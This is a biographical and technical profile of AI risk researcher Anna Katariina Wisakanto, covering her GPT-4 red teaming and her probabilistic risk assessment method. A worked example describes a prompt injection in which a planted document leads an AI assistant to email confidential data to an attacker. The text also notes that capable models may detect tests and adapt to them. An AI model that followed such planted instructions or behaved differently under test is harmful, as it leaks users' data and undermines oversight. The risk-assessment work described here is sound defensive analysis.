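# Anna Katariina Wisakanto: career in AI risk assessment and ethics

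## Who is Anna Katariina Wisakanto, and how did she come to work on AI risk?

Anna Katariina Wisakanto is a Finnish researcher who studies how advanced AI systems could cause harm and how to judge the likelihood and scale of that harm. As of 2026, she is a Senior Researcher at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, and a Research Affiliate at the University of Oxford. She also sits on the EU's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who, according to the European Commission, alert the EU's AI Office to risks of large-scale harm and advise it on how to classify and evaluate AI models. The methods for such judgements are still unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), which Wisakanto wrote with 28 co-authors, covers the problems that remain unsolved.

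People in her field, AI risk assessment, ask the usual questions of safety engineering about AI, such as what could go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. The systems that worry regulators most are general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, has special rules for them. One example is GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the model scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam and got 92 per cent on the theory questions for beginner sommeliers, though OpenAI trained it specifically for neither. An engineer who assesses a pump knows what it is for, but nobody can list every use of a model like this and check each one.

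Wisakanto came to work on AI risk partly through red teaming, which means testing an AI system by trying to make it behave harmfully or unsafely. Developers often report the results in a system card, a published account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards. Wisakanto was among the outside testers whose work contributed to the system card OpenAI attached to its GPT-4 report.

### Engineering physics in Gothenburg

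Public information about Wisakanto's early career comes mostly from short biographies on the websites of organisations she belongs to. The fullest is an undated profile from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It says she holds a BSc in Engineering Physics from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden, and "pursued" MSc studies there in Complex Adaptive Systems, the study of systems whose many parts adjust to one another, such as markets. The profile doesn't list a master's degree. CARMA adds that she wrote her thesis at Chalmers on quantum error correction and has a background in philosophy, but it doesn't name a philosophy degree. Neither organisation gives a graduation year.

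Quantum error correction is meant to protect the information in a quantum computer, whose basic units, qubits, pick up errors very easily. A bit flip swaps a qubit's 0 and 1, while a phase flip changes the relation between the two states but leaves the 0 and 1 in place. Both can happen at once. Besides the thesis, Wisakanto co-wrote a research paper on quantum error correction.

*Error-rate-agnostic decoding of topological stabilizer codes* (Hammar, Orekhov and colleagues, 2021) presented a new decoder, the program that works out how to repair such errors. These codes spread one qubit's worth of information over a grid of physical qubits. Measurements on small groups of neighbours reveal that something has gone wrong nearby, but many different patterns of error would produce the same measurements. These patterns fall into four classes, and any repair from the right class works, so the decoder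 has to pick the likeliest class. A maximum-likelihood decoder does this by estimating the total probability of all the patterns in each class. This is the best possible approach in principle, but the calculation has to be repeated for each new error rate. The new decoder keeps just two numbers for each class: the weight *w* of its likeliest patterns, and the number *N* of patterns that share this weight. Weight is a count of errors in which the rarer kinds count for more. It depends on the ratio of phase flips to bit flips but not on the overall error rate, so the decoder can search for the lightest patterns without knowing that rate. It uses the rate only at the end, when it scores each class as *N* times e^(−β*w*), where β shrinks as errors become more common. In one example, one class had a single pattern of weight 10 and another had twelve patterns of weight 11. The first class scores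 higher when errors are rare, but the second overtakes it once an extra unit of weight lowers a pattern's probability by less than a factor of twelve. In simulations the decoder matched maximum-likelihood decoders for moderate grid sizes or low error rates. With all kinds of error equally common, enlarging the grid kept helping until the error rate reached about 18 per cent, against roughly 18.5 per cent for maximum-likelihood decoders. The decoder falls short of the optimum on large grids with high error rates, and it runs much more slowly than approximate decoders that trade accuracy for speed. The simulations also assumed flawless measurements, which real machines cannot make.

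Wisakanto is the fourth of the paper's seven authors, and her listed affiliation is the physics department of the University of Gothenburg, not Chalmers. The corresponding author, Mats Granath, worked in the same department. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative counts the decoder as part of her research and notes that it appeared in *Physical Review A*. Her authorship is good evidence that she did research in quantum physics, but it doesn't show how much she contributed to this result.

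### Ericsson, McKinsey and Cambridge

CARMA dates her work in AI from 2018, three years before the decoder paper, so she took up AI before she left physics.

Some of that work was at Ericsson, the Swedish maker of mobile-network equipment, where she was a machine-learning engineer. She worked on identifying new types of fault, managing drone airspace, and predicting how users move, which helps a network prepare to hand a phone from one mast to the next. Later she was an AI consultant at QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is the only one of her host organisations to name either employer, and it gives no dates for them. It places Ericsson before McKinsey and Cambridge but does not say which of those two came first. They may have overlapped, since the European Leadership Network, a network of people who work on European security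 policy, describes her as advising industry leaders on new technologies when she is not busy with academic projects.

Wisakanto became a Visiting Scholar at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2022, according to the European Leadership Network. The centre opened in 2016 and studies the nature, ethics and impact of AI. University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* lists historians, literary scholars and designers among its people, alongside philosophers and machine-learning researchers. The university confirms her affiliation, which is otherwise documented in her own biographies, by calling her a former member of the centre in a notice about the EU's Scientific Panel. The notice gives no end date for her visit.

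At Cambridge she moved from building automated systems to asking what they do to the people who rely on them. According to *AI redefines risk but are we managing it right*, an interview with Finland's State Treasury (Valtiokonttori), she studied their effect on people's capacity for decision-making. The European Leadership Network describes this research as lying between the philosophy of AI, cognitive science and complex adaptive systems, and dealing mainly with "human cognitive and moral autonomy", roughly a person's ability to think and judge for themselves. None of her biographies lists a publication from this research, so it is hard to tell how far she took it.

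### Why automated decisions worried her

The closest thing to an explanation of her motives is a short statement she wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. The institute publishes the reasons that members of its research community care about AI existential safety, the work of preventing AI from causing a catastrophe that humanity could not recover from. Her statement is in an undated profile, *Anna Katariina Wisakanto*, which gives her affiliation as Chalmers. This suggests that she wrote it before her time at Cambridge or near its start.

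She begins with what she calls risks from global systems, which she thinks get too little research given the stakes. Her example is a worldwide network of automated decision-making systems that reinforce one another, and she is concerned about its effect on human thinking. It could damage individuals' ability "to make value decisions with our moral faculties in place". Society as a whole might come to share a picture of reality that no longer matches the natural world, in which some arbitrary ideas spread everywhere and persist. Cultural development could then slow down, and the ideas people would need to recognise an existential risk or secure a good future might not survive.

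As an illustration, though not one of hers, suppose a recruiter, a loan officer and a news editor each approve whatever a ranking system puts at the top. Their approvals become data for the next version of the system, which ranks similar things higher still. After enough rounds, the three have had little practice at judging cases for themselves. Their judgement has drifted, and so have the rankings they would use to check it. This can happen without anyone being malicious or any machine escaping human control.

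Wisakanto describes damage to a society's ability to notice that it is in danger. This differs from the familiar picture of AI catastrophe, in which a very capable system pursues a goal its makers did not intend. If she is right, such damage would make every other risk harder to manage, which is a reason to take it seriously even if it never directly caused a disaster.

However, the statement is only a paragraph long, and it doesn't explain how the systems would reinforce one another or how to measure whether moral judgement is getting weaker. A sceptic could add that newspapers, churches and television have all spread arbitrary ideas widely without stopping cultural development. She would probably answer that AI systems are "interconnected" and may all drift the same way as they learn from one another's output, whereas rival newspapers can correct each other. Whether AI systems do drift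 together is an empirical question that the statement does not try to answer.

CARMA says she still studies human cognitive and moral autonomy alongside her work there. In the interview with Valtiokonttori, she said she worried that "people's sense of their own agency may weaken".

By then she also belonged to several networks. The European Leadership Network lists her as one of its own members and as a member of New European Voices on Existential Risk, of the Future of Life Institute's AI safety community and of the European Network for AI Safety. These memberships show her interests and whom she could talk to, but they are weaker evidence of the work she did.

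### Testing GPT-4

She arrived in Cambridge in 2022, the year OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4. Recruitment started in August, the month OpenAI finished training the model, and eventually brought in more than 50 people. OpenAI approached researchers and people in industry with experience of a particular kind of risk, in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risks, law, education, healthcare and alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend).

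The testers worked with early versions of the model, including one with few safeguards, and later with versions that had some of the planned protections. OpenAI says it first guessed which areas carried the most risk, had experts test them, adjusted the plan, and then ran further rounds as it added protections. The findings led to changes in the model. For instance, after experts showed that an early version would answer certain questions about dangerous chemicals, OpenAI collected extra training data to teach the model to refuse them.

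Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers for the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI's red team*. Each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of the interviewees were paid about $100 an hour. At that rate, the work would have paid between $1,000 and $4,000 in total. Wisakanto is not on the newspaper's list of interviewees, so her own hours and pay could have been different.

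The evidence for her part in the testing is stronger than for anything else in her early career because it comes from OpenAI itself. In its acknowledgements, the company thanks 41 testers by name, including Wisakanto, for helping to test its models at an early stage and for informing its risk assessments and the system card. OpenAI adds that taking part is not an endorsement of its deployment plans or policies. Wisakanto now advises a regulator, so it matters that her name in the document cannot count as approval of the decision to release GPT-4.

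It is unknown what Wisakanto tested, because OpenAI does not match names to subjects and neither CARMA nor the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says. Several other testers described their work to Murgia. Roya Pakzad tested for gender, racial and religious bias in English and Farsi, Heather Frase looked at whether the model could aid crimes, and Anna Mills, who teaches writing at a community college, tested for learning loss. Overreliance, one of the twelve risks in the system card, is close to what Wisakanto was studying at Cambridge, but there is no evidence that she tested for it. The Oxford profile credits her with "research informing its risk assessments", but OpenAI's slightly more modest description of people who helped to test a model is safer to rely on.

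It is also unclear how OpenAI found her. The other testers included José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia, and Lexin Zhou, from the same Valencian institute. The University of Cambridge now lists Hernández-Orallo among the Leverhulme Centre's academics. OpenAI may have found her through Cambridge, or the overlap may be chance, since the field was small then.

OpenAI itself set out the exercise's limits as a way of assessing risk. The testers tended to have ties to English-speaking Western countries and a university education or industry experience, and the company thought the way it found them probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester, according to Murgia. Testers who looked at national security found that the model's answers became considerably safer over the months of testing, but Pakzad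 still found overt stereotypes about marginalised communities in the later versions. Frase argued that testing has to continue after release because "things behave differently once they're actually in use". OpenAI called the red teaming very useful but not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks. In her own work on risk assessment, Wisakanto later criticised reliance on red teaming.

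## What is her role at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, and who works with her?

Wisakanto does most of her published work on risk assessment at CARMA, which describes itself in *Managing the Risks of Transformative AI* as a research and policy think tank. Richard Mallah founded and leads it. Its team page lists a dozen people, some part-time, not counting advisers. CARMA is legally a project of the American charity Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs. CARMA's stated purpose is to lower the risks to people and the environment from "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change society as a whole. It expects no single safeguard to be enough, so it works on several layers of protection at once.

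CARMA has five research programmes. Wisakanto's is Comprehensive Risk Assessment, which develops methods and tools for people who have to judge how dangerous an AI system is. CARMA started the programme because it thinks existing techniques miss much of the risk from general-purpose AI. Public Security Policy models coming threats and looks for ways to prevent them or repair the damage. Geostrategic Dynamics studies how AI could cause conflict between states and companies. Offense/Defense Dynamics studies what determines whether people use a new AI capability constructively or destructively. The technical safety programme looks for ways to control powerful AI agents that are hard to align with human aims.

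### What she does there

She probably joined CARMA in 2024, though CARMA has not published the date. As of May that year, the European Leadership Network's profile of her did not mention CARMA, and in November CARMA released an early version of her programme's assessment workbook, according to its project page *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*. She could have joined earlier if the profile was out of date.

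On its team page, CARMA calls her "a researcher and strategist" who leads the Comprehensive Risk Assessment project. That page has a 2024 copyright notice and was still online in June 2026. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls her a Senior Researcher at CARMA in an undated profile that was online in July 2026. The Oxford profile is probably newer, since it includes her seat on the EU's Scientific Panel and CARMA's page does not. CARMA already used the title Senior Researcher for her colleague Daniel Kroth, so she may have been promoted, but neither organisation mentions a promotion.

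CARMA writes that she "leads" the project, while Oxford writes that she "led the establishment" of the programme and the research behind its method. Oxford's wording leaves open whether she was still running the programme in 2026.

According to CARMA, she models the pathways that connect AI capabilities to harm on a global scale and identifies those that pose the greatest risk. A risk pathway is a chain of causes running from a feature of an AI system to a harm in society. In a simple example from Ziosi and colleagues, a moderately well-funded criminal group wants to attack small businesses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The group uses AI to collect email addresses, write the malicious software and compose convincing messages. Because each step now takes less skill and time, the group attacks more often and succeeds more often, and small businesses lose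 more money. Writing code and writing emails are harmless abilities on their own, so an assessor who tested them separately might miss the danger. Mapping the chain lets the assessor consider how likely each step is and where a safeguard would break it.

### Her collaborators

The programme's main publication, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), describes a method for assessing AI risk that borrows from nuclear power and aerospace. Wisakanto wrote it with three CARMA colleagues, Mallah, Joe Rogero and Avyay Casheekar.

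Mallah has worked in machine learning and AI for more than twenty years. During the financial crisis he worked at BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, where CARMA describes him as heading enterprise risk management systems. SCAI's *Richard Mallah* (2025), a profile for a conference on AI in Singapore, more specifically describes him as heading their development. This experience is relevant because a financial crisis is a rare event in which losses spread from one institution to the next, and CARMA worries about AI harms that would spread through society in a similar way. He later co-led a centre at the consulting firm Keystone Strategy whose work included auditing AI.

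Mallah has been at the Future of Life Institute since 2014 and works part-time as its chief strategist on AI safety, alongside his work at CARMA. Wisakanto belonged to the institute's research community, so they may have met through it, but neither has said how she came to CARMA.

Rogero is a former reliability engineer. He has used failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each part of a system could fail and what would follow, and event trees, which branch from one event into its possible outcomes. Both are standard in the industries whose methods the programme borrows, and he is the only one of the four whose CARMA biography describes using them on engineering problems. CARMA doesn't name the industry he worked in. He works at CARMA part-time and also writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another AI safety organisation.

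Casheekar, a research assistant on the team, has worked on reducing jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to ignore its safeguards) and on forecasting the growth of AI chips. He also knows the EU AI Act from analysing the work of Joint Technical Committee 21, which writes technical standards for AI.

CARMA links a few other people to its risk assessment work. Kroth, who works mainly on public security and previously worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, contributes to Wisakanto's programme. So does Akash Wasil, a policy researcher who has written about how governments can prepare for AI emergencies. Corin Katzke, a research associate in risk assessment, helps clarify concepts such as agency and structure scenario-based models. CARMA doesn't say how much time any of them spends on this work.

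### Open problems in risk management

Wisakanto and Mallah also work with people outside CARMA. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, from February 2026, has 29 authors, of whom only Wisakanto and Mallah are from CARMA. Ziosi and colleagues wrote it because most risk management standards for AI predate general-purpose models and assume a system with one narrow job. They go through the stages of risk management in order: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding which are acceptable, and reducing the rest. For each stage they list unsolved problems and the people best placed to work on them, but they deliberately propose no solutions.

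They sort the problems into those where researchers don't agree on the answer, those where AI companies' practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people broadly agree on what to do but aren't doing it properly.

One conflict with established practice is over how much risk is acceptable. Safety-critical industries set limits on harm. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies mostly set limits on capability, adding safeguards once a model can do a certain thing. This is practical because companies can test for capabilities, but how dangerous a capability is depends on who has access to the model and what defences exist. Without an estimate of harm, it is hard to tell whether the safeguards are strong enough.

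Choosing a baseline for measuring risk is a problem of implementation. Many companies look at marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds compared with a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline moves with each release, total risk can climb without anyone noticing. In a hypothetical example, if every new model is 10 per cent riskier than the one before, the risk more than doubles in eight releases. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies don't share a baseline, so their results are hard to compare.

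Researchers also disagree about how to build a risk model that covers enough. Engineers can often learn from past failures, but some AI risks, such as humans losing control of a system, have no relevant history. Databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and tend to collect the cases that attract publicity, not the most likely or most serious ones. Expert judgement can fill some gaps, but nobody has worked out how far to trust it here. Turning the result into a single number can make the estimate look more precise than it is.

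None of these arguments can be credited to Wisakanto personally, because the paper doesn't identify who wrote each passage and states that authors don't necessarily endorse everything in it. It cites her 2025 method several times as one of the emerging attempts to model AI risk, but this isn't independent recognition, because she and Mallah are among the authors.

### Did her work shape the EU's Code of Practice?

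Oxford claims that the CARMA research "has informed" the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how providers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act. In a statement published in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Code's drafting chairs call it a voluntary tool. They add that its safety and security chapter concerns only the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm.

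The final chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) came out in July 2025. Its ten commitments, glossary and list of systemic risks mention neither CARMA nor Wisakanto's paper. This is only weak evidence against Oxford's claim, because those parts cite hardly any research. A rare exception is a report by the research organisation RAND on securing AI models against theft.

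Several requirements resemble her method. Providers have to write scenarios in which a systemic risk could occur, base a risk model on them, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The glossary defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the "pathways" by which a risk might materialise. The possible sources of risk include a model's capabilities and its affordances (roughly, what its tools and setting allow it to do), and Wisakanto's method starts from both.

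But the drafters could have found all of this elsewhere. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and engineers have traced pathways to accidents for decades. The drafters also treat risk modelling as another name for threat modelling, which was already common in AI safety.

The dates make it unlikely that she was the source of the word "pathways". CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates the first draft to 14 November 2024. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, that draft already required "a continuous and thorough analysis of the pathways to systemic risks" from providers, and the law firm DLA Piper reported the same requirement. The drafters had started work in September, and CARMA released its workbook in November. Her paper followed in April 2025, after written feedback on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had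 closed on 30 March. The workbook could still have influenced later drafts, and the paper could have influenced revisions in the three months before the final version.

The Code also differs from her approach in an important way: how companies decide whether to release a model. Her method produces risk estimates that a company can use to make that decision. Under the Code, providers normally base it on levels of capability, and adding risk estimates to those levels is optional. They do have to estimate risk as part of their analysis, but a verbal rating such as "moderate" is allowed. Even if her work influenced the chapter, the drafters did not make numerical risk estimates the basis for release.

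Her ideas could plausibly have reached the Code's drafters. Marta Ziosi, the first author of *Open Problems*, was a vice-chair of the working group on risk assessment, as was Alexander Zacherl, whom the paper thanks in its acknowledgements. Ziosi works at the Oxford initiative that published the claim, so her colleagues there may know something that isn't public. But *Open Problems* dates from 2026 and can't show what Ziosi or Zacherl read while drafting the Code.

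A published submission would be better evidence, but CARMA does not appear to have released one. By contrast, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, says that it gave written feedback on several drafts, contributed to all four working groups, and saw most of its recommendations reflected in the final text. The public evidence indicates that Wisakanto's method is similar to the Code and that she has personal links to two of its drafters, but it doesn't show that any requirement came from her.

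Her work on how to apply the Code is much better documented. Providers who sign it must use risk modelling methods that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond current best practice. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati et al., April 2026), which she co-wrote with Ziosi and 15 others, addresses which methods qualify. The answer matters for her own research because a provider could use a method like hers to comply with the Code, even though the drafters never named it.

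## How does the risk assessment method she led work?

Wisakanto and her CARMA co-authors built their method on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which engineers trace how harm could occur and estimate how likely and severe each route is. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the use of PRA at nuclear plants in Japan and the United States.

Engineers at a nuclear plant most want to avoid damage to the reactor core. To estimate how likely that is, they take an event that could start an accident, such as a power cut, and draw an event tree showing where safety systems or operators could succeed or fail. They give each branch a probability and multiply along each path. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, the backup generators then fail one time in 500, and the operators fail to restore power in time one time in 10.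 That sequence would damage the core about once in 100,000 years. The 1 in 500 would come from a fault tree, which traces a failure back to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it.

PRA became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme, according to Wisakanto and colleagues. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) names the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree. The chemical industry also adopted PRA, and NASA and BSEE, the American offshore safety regulator, explored its use for oil and gas in a joint study, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*.

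### Why AI is harder to assess than a reactor

An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the figures. A neural network has no separable parts with known failure rates. Its behaviour also changes as developers fine-tune it and release new versions, and it may meet its objective in ways they never anticipated. Wisakanto and colleagues compare this to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Harm from AI is also harder to contain than damage from a failed rocket, because it can spread through markets, institutions and other software.

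The paper reviews six methods AI developers use to check for danger, including red teaming, which Wisakanto had practised on GPT-4. She and her colleagues consider red teaming valuable for finding possible failures but badly limited. When testers can't get a model to do something dangerous, they often can't tell whether it is incapable or they haven't found the right approach. Wisakanto and her colleagues expect testers to routinely miss some capabilities, so red teaming gives only a lower bound on how dangerous a model is.

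Suppose a trick gets past a model's safeguards once in 1,000 tries. A team that tries it 500 times has about a 61 per cent chance of never seeing it work, but if a million users each tried it once, it would work for about 1,000 of them.

The paper makes other criticisms of red teaming. Testers lack a systematic map of the possible threats and don't measure risk in numbers. More capable models can detect a test and adapt to it. The findings also tend to stay separate from other evidence, so nobody works out what they mean for society.

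Benchmarks and model evaluations share the lower-bound problem. Benchmarks are standardised tests that often measure a model's capability instead of its safety, so a company can pass off a more capable model as a safer one. Evaluations are broader, but evaluators choose a limited set of scenarios beforehand. Company scaling policies, which tie safeguards to a model's level of capability, sort complicated risks into a few coarse categories and usually leave the company to judge itself. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers can make their task easier by defining that use too narrowly, and one false claim can invalidate the whole argument. Internal auditors lack independence, and external auditors see less of the system.

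The complaints about scaling policies concern versions from 2023 and 2024. Companies have since revised the policies, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records, but at least one still lacked numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised a company for not explicitly estimating the probability and size of each harm.

Wisakanto and colleagues also rated the methods on nine criteria. They rated PRA high on seven, medium on fineness of detail and low on objectivity. They were rating their own approach, so the high ratings are weak evidence of its quality, but the low rating is more informative.

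### Finding hazards and tracing where they lead

The method has three parts. In the first, aspect-oriented hazard analysis, assessors look for hazards (properties or situations that could lead to harm) by working through a list of "aspects", so that they don't rely on the hazards already widely discussed. The aspects fall into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge covers risky subjects like biology and cybersecurity. Affordances are the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act. Impact domains are the parts of people's lives, society and nature that could be harmed. The list has about sixty aspects in ten groups, and assessors add hazards specific to their system.

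Assessors imagine each aspect of the system in turn reaching the highest level plausible for that system while everything else stays the same, and consider what harm becomes possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. It could show, for example, how well a system would have to reason before it could manipulate people effectively.

Assessors also look for harm from both a system's competence and its incompetence. A system that plans well could help someone attack a power grid, and one with a poor grasp of cause and effect could make disastrous decisions while running a nuclear plant. According to the paper, competence is likely to cause the larger harms, though standard tests are better at catching incompetence. Finally, assessors look at combinations of abilities and access. Logical reasoning, cybersecurity knowledge and privileged network access may each be manageable,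 but a system with all three could plan a sophisticated attack.

The method sacrifices depth for breadth. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this tradeoff because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

In the second part, risk pathway modelling, assessors connect these aspects to harms. Working forwards, they might trace a path from advanced reasoning to the exploitation of a software flaw, and then to a failure of critical infrastructure. Working backwards, they might start from mass manipulation and find that it would require detailed psychological modelling, which in turn needs strong reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. Working in both directions helps them find pathways they would miss by working in only one.

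The paper also lists mechanisms, called propagation operators, by which harm spreads or grows. In one example, an AI system makes biased diagnoses. The small harms add up, other hospitals adopt similar models that make the same errors, and doctors come to depend on the systems. As a result, a fault that looked minor in one clinic affects the health of a whole group of people.

The third part, uncertainty management, is about making estimates when there is little data. Assessors split a scenario into steps and estimate each one separately. The paper gives a simplified formula:

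P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Assessors estimate each probability after the first by assuming that the previous step has happened, because the steps may be linked. For example, a model good enough to write malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Assessors record their evidence, their assumptions and how much the result would change if a key assumption were wrong. They can use results from the other six methods as evidence for individual steps, so those methods remain useful despite the paper's criticisms.

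### From the workbook to the report card

CARMA turned the method into a workbook made up of a spreadsheet and a guide. Assessors choose one of eleven levels of thoroughness and a time period, such as one or five years. They then enter scenarios and give each a severity level and a likelihood level, both of which are broad bands. The spreadsheet looks up the risk level, from 0 to 9, for each combination. The table gives the lower limits of the severity levels for deaths and damage, but assessors can also judge severity by other effects, such as unemployment or environmental damage.

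| Likelihood in the period | Marginal: 1+ deaths or $10m+ | Tragic: 20+ deaths or $200m+ | Severe: 700+ deaths or $7bn+ | Devastating: 40,000+ deaths or $40bn+ | Extreme: 3.5m+ deaths or $35tn+ | Globally catastrophic: 500m+ deaths or $400tn+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 to certain | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
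| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Below 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The death thresholds are rounded products of successive Fibonacci numbers (21, 34, 55, 89, 144), so each step up is bigger than the last. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this pattern to reflect how harm from AI can cascade, and picked the starting point to give thresholds of a practical size.

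The risk levels roughly follow expected deaths. For example, a 1 in 100 chance of 700 deaths (seven expected deaths) and a 1 in 100 million chance of 500 million deaths (five expected deaths) both score 6.

The scales also contain some apparent mistakes. No probability band covers chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so an assessor scoring a global catastrophe with a 1 in a billion chance gets a 6 by picking the band above the gap and a 0 by picking the band below. The $40 billion threshold is probably missing a zero, since the levels on either side of it equal $10 million per death. The unemployment scale falls from 12 million people at the fourth level to 15,000 at the fifth. These mistakes would be easy to fix, but they matter because the tool is meant to make assessors consistent.

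The report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects and the highest for the whole system. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum because averaging would let many harmless scenarios hide a dangerous one. The drawback is that a system with one scenario at level 6 gets the same overall risk level as a system with fifty. The workbook's second output shows the difference by counting the scenarios in each combination of bands. A third output records the reasoning behind every score. The report card can also sort the risks into six types of breakdown in society, such as failure of infrastructure or government.

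### A worked example

Wisakanto and colleagues trace one pathway from start to finish but don't score it. In this pathway, an attacker plants a misleading document in the files an AI assistant consults before answering. The scores and details that follow are illustrative.

Suppose a software supplier uses the assistant, and the assessors look one year ahead. The hazard comes from the assistant's ability to take in outside documents, which belongs to the group of aspects called agency. The assessors estimate a 1 in 5 chance that an attacker gets a document with hidden instructions into the files. When an employee's question brings up the document, the assistant may follow the hidden instructions. In red teaming, such instructions worked 30 per cent of the time, so the assessors use 0.3 and note the source. If the instructions work, the assistant emails confidential data to the attacker, and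 the company's mail filter misses this one time in 10. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.3 by 0.1 gives 0.006, or about 1 in 170. If the leak would cost $30 million, it is a marginal harm with a risk level of 3.

The leaked data might also include passwords to customers' systems. The assessors think 1 in 50 such leaks would let attackers cause $10 billion of damage. The chance falls to about 1 in 8,300, but the harm is now severe, so the risk level is 4. The report card shows 4 for agency, and for the whole system if no other group scores higher.

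The 30 per cent figure is the weakest part of this estimate. If ten questions brought up the document, each with a separate 30 per cent chance of triggering the instructions, the instructions would work at least once about 97 per cent of the time. With the other figures unchanged, the smaller leak would rise to level 4 and the larger one would stay at level 4. The report card would look the same, although the underlying risk would have more than tripled.

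### How far can anyone trust the numbers?

One objection to the method is the false precision that Ziosi and colleagues warn about. At a workshop Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts, participants doubted that detailed models were worth building when there was so little evidence. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands that are meant to limit false precision. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) similarly suggests that an evaluator say "between 25% and 50%" instead of "40%".

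Bands show that an estimate is rough, but the estimate can still be wrong. If assessors underestimate each of three steps by a factor of three, the result is 27 times too low, which is more than the width of a band. The workbook uses the width of the bands in place of separate error margins, and the paper leaves better ways of showing assessors' uncertainty to future research.

The stronger reply is that decision-makers have to act anyway, and the alternatives are worse. Wisakanto and colleagues think a documented estimate serves decision-makers better than the word "plausible". A Hoover Institution paper on quantitative risk analysis supports this view, arguing that verbal assessments mix facts with preferences and give no rational way to compare risks. But it also says that a quantitative analysis should rest on a complete set of known failure scenarios, which nobody has for AI.

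The estimates are also hard to check. As Jackson and colleagues point out, flood modelers can compare their predictions with flood records, but the AI catastrophes being modeled haven't happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the assessment. They suggest partial checks, such as seeing whether the conclusions hold when the inputs change, though a model can pass these checks and still be wrong.

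Assessors may also disagree, and Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the method's results "may not be perfectly reproducible". Team members estimate separately, compare their reasoning where they are far apart, and then keep the highest estimate that remains. This guards against complacency, but it also means that one pessimist can set the score, and larger teams will tend to produce higher scores. The researchers add that assessors need to be honest and free of bad incentives, which is difficult if the developer is paying them.

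Unknown hazards are the hardest problem. The paper says that its method can't fully deal with them or guarantee safety. A systematic list should catch some hazards that people would otherwise overlook, but PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, a page on the project's website, warns that ready-made categories could also narrow assessors' thinking. Jackson and colleagues observe that many risk models may give only a lower bound on risk because they cover only some of the possible scenarios, which makes them less suitable for showing that a system is safe. Wisakanto also signed that paper, and it describes the same weakness she and her colleagues found in red teaming. Her method also gives only a lower bound, though probably a more complete one than red teaming alone.

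Thorough assessments are also expensive, and they can go out of date quickly as AI advances. Outsiders may not get the access they need to a company's system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* criticises companies for not estimating the risk that remains after their safeguards, but it also argues that nobody should need a detailed formal assessment to see the danger, given how little the field understands. The two views may be compatible, since Rogero, one of Wisakanto's co-authors, writes for the institute, and a formal assessment could still persuade people who don't find the danger obvious.

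### Has anyone used it?

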